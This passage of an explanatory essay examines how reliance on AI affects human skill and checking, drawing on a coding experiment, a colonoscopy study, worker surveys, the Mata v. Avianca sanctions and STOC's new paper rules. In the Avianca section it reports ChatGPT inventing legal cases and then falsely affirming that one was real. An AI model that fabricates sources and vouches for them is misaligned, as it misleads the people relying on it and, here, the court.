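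The programmers with AI were slightly faster, but the difference could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, whereas four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The programmers without AI probably learned more partly because they made more mistakes. They each typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the programmers what the quiz later covered.

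Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
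| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote their own code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects people from the harm. To test that, a trial would have to assign people to different ways of using AI.

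The experiment lasted about an hour and paid people a flat fee to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it again at work. The experiment also did not test whether those who scored badly would later accept more faulty AI code, although that seems likely for code that uses Trio. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so the effect is not confined to beginners. The result gives some support to the fear that AI will reduce the supply of people trained to check its work, but most professional skills take years to build.

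Employers could try to prevent this by telling trainees to do some tasks without AI, but Shen and Tamkin's early pilots suggest that such a rule would be hard to enforce. In one, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers made the rule more explicit. The researchers eventually switched to a recruitment service that let them record participants' screens.

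Two other studies that Shen and Tamkin cite found that gains from AI did not last once people worked without it. In one, by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on the next task alone. In the other, Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with it but not once it was gone. People in these studies did not learn from the work they had delegated, though they did not necessarily become worse than before.

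Most studies of everyday AI use do not include a test without AI, so they cannot distinguish what people learned from what AI helped them do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments for which AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so the gap does not show how much AI contributed.

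### Endoscopists before and after AI

Bainbridge predicted that experienced operators would lose skills they stopped practising. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark suspicious spots. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

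*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. Once AI was available, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. In the examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

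Because most patients have no adenoma to find, a six-point drop across all patients means a larger drop among those who have one. If 40% of the patients in both periods had an adenoma, the doctors' detection rate among them fell from 71% to 56%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In an article carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that detection fell in several centres and among most of the doctors.

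Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. For example, patients might have been healthier in the second period. A change in age or sex does not explain the result. Men and people over 60 are more likely to have adenomas, but after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. Applied to the original rate, that would mean a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%. Patients could still have differed in ways the researchers did not adjust for.

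Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The centres did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors seeing many more patients may have looked less carefully. The examinations with AI also had a detection rate of only 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months before. Trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so something may have lowered the rate for all patients in the second period. Doctors who expected the AI to mark adenomas may also have searched less carefully even when it was on.

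If AI was responsible, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 examinations to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that doctors who constantly use AI can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen might scan the bowel less actively when no marker will appear.

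Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control. These doctors had them, doing nearly half of the second period's examinations without AI, but the detection rate still fell. If the cause was reduced attention, more manual practice alone may not help. Hospitals might do better to monitor each doctor's detection rate in examinations done without AI and tell the doctor when it drops.

Yuichi Mori, who co-authored the study, told Scientific American that more studies need to confirm the effect and that nobody has an established remedy for it. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then measure how well both groups perform without it. Comparing the groups over the same months would rule out seasonal changes and any shared rise in workload as explanations.

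### What workers say about their own judgement

Surveys cover far more kinds of work than trials do, but they rely on what people say about themselves. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office and other knowledge work. The respondents described 936 times they had used it, and rated how much critical thinking they had done and how much effort it took. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

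This resembles what Lee and Moray found in their juice plant, where operators weighed trust in the machine against confidence in themselves. But the survey cannot show that confidence in AI made anyone think less. Workers may have been confident because the task was easy, and easy tasks need less thought. Thinking less also does not necessarily lead to worse judgement if the system is very reliable.

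Another survey (Gerlich, 2025) found that more frequent users of AI did worse on critical thinking. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture cause and effect. People who dislike thinking hard may use AI more, which would produce the same result.

Surveys are a poor way to measure how well people judge AI output, because people cannot report the errors they missed. Suppose two lawyers each review 100 AI drafts, of which ten are faulty. The careful lawyer catches nine of the faulty drafts and the careless one catches three. When asked how often the AI's drafts are faulty, the careful lawyer answers 9% and the careless one 3%, because each believes she caught every mistake. As far as the careless lawyer can tell, she has more reason to trust the AI. A researcher who took both answers at face value would conclude that the careless lawyer was using a more accurate system.

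People's estimates of how much AI helps them are easier to test, and they look inflated. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work, since people can use AI to do unimportant things quickly. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

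The answers were mostly consistent with one another. METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which fits with finding it valuable. But consistency only shows that people's beliefs are stable, and METR had already found stable but mistaken beliefs in its first trial.

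METR examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done work for which AI is less useful.

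The survey may not represent technical workers either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. A manager might give a less biased estimate of output, but would miss the same hidden errors as everyone else unless someone checked a sample of the work.

### Invented cases in a court filing

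Documented failures fill part of this gap, because in each case an opponent, a court or an investigator has established that the work was wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known example, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. His opinion describes how the lawyers came to submit the faulty work.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier cases to support a reply, and it invented several, with judges and quotations. Schwartz could have discovered this by looking for the decisions in a law library or a full legal database. But his firm's database gave him only limited access to federal cases, and he did not believe that ChatGPT could make cases up. When he asked ChatGPT whether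 one of the cases was real, it replied that it was.

Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca did not read any of the cases. He had known Schwartz for many years and trusted his research. He checked mainly that the text flowed and had no serious grammatical errors, and text from a language model almost always passes both checks.

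Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find cases that Mata's lawyers had cited, which ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel thought the case would have looked very different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised doubts. He fined them $5,000 and required them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

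The case is evidence of what happens when each person in a chain assumes that someone or something else has already checked the work. Schwartz relied on ChatGPT, and LoDuca relied on Schwartz. The first people to check were their opponents, who would benefit from finding a fault. Both lawyers were competent to do the check that would have exposed the fabrication, so the case gives little support to the argument that people cannot delegate work they cannot evaluate.

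Damien Charlotin's database of such cases does not count the documents that lawyers drafted with AI and checked properly. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for ten cases, looks them all up and deletes the two that do not exist leaves no record of having done so. If the number of reported cases doubles, lawyers may have become more careless, they may be using AI more, or courts may have become better at noticing the errors.

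### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for papers that may be correct but that their authors do not understand. Such papers are harder to deal with than false citations, which are easy to expose once somebody looks for them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. Authors who do this might be unable to answer basic questions when they present their work.

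They also leave the checking to others, since an author who submits a proof she cannot judge saves her own time by using the reviewers'. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list of submissions eventually showed 1,665.

The main rules are as follows.

| Rule | Purpose or likely effect |
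|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions | Limits the number of papers that reviewers must read |
| All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper | Puts the author's reputation at risk |
| Authors must post the paper publicly before the deadline | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without leaking a secret |
| An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the paper | Gives reviewers evidence of whether the author understands it |
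| Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose substantial use | Allows help without hiding where it came from |

The talk is the most direct test of understanding. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear in the recording and explain why the problem matters, how the proof works and what made it difficult. Authors may use AI to help with slides and organisation, but not to give the talk. Without a recording, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the recording, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

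Pretending takes more effort under this rule, but it is still possible. A person could ask an AI system for a clear explanation, rehearse it and deliver it well. Follow-up questions would be harder to prepare for, which is why Peh and colleagues included them in their test of work with AI. The STOC recording contains no questions, and the committee will have accepted the paper before an audience can ask any in June 2027.

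The rule can also lead reviewers to reject good work. Someone who fully understands a correct proof may explain it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or speaking a foreign language. Under the instructions, production quality will not count, but a reviewer with a large pile of papers may use a weak talk as a convenient reason to reject one. In the terms used for AI advice, rejecting good work this way would be a false alarm, and the number of false alarms depends on how reviewers use their discretion.

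Watching the talks is feasible. If all 1,665 papers have one, the talks total between 555 and about 830 hours. Split among the committee's 99 members, that is six to eight hours each, or about three times as long if three people watch each talk. Reading the papers takes far more time. A short talk could be a quick way to decide which papers need closer attention, if authors who understand their work tend to give better talks.

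Even a perfect test of whether an author understands a proof would not show that the proof is correct. An expert can understand her argument and still overlook a gap in it, and an AI system can produce a correct proof that its nominal author could not explain. STOC still requires every paper to contain proofs that let readers verify its main claims in full, and reviewers remain responsible for their decisions even if they use AI.

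FOCS, the other leading conference, is surveying researchers about how it should change, according to the introduction to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes that AI proofs of results such as the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis have left his colleagues both fascinated and uneasy. They would still be uneasy if every AI proof were correct, because conferences also exist so that researchers can learn from one another.

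STOC will tell authors on 1 February 2027 which papers it has accepted. Its committee plans to keep the rules that work and drop the others, but all of them apply to every submission this year. If the talks in June are good, the committee will have trouble telling whether the recordings, the public posting or some authors' decision not to submit was responsible.
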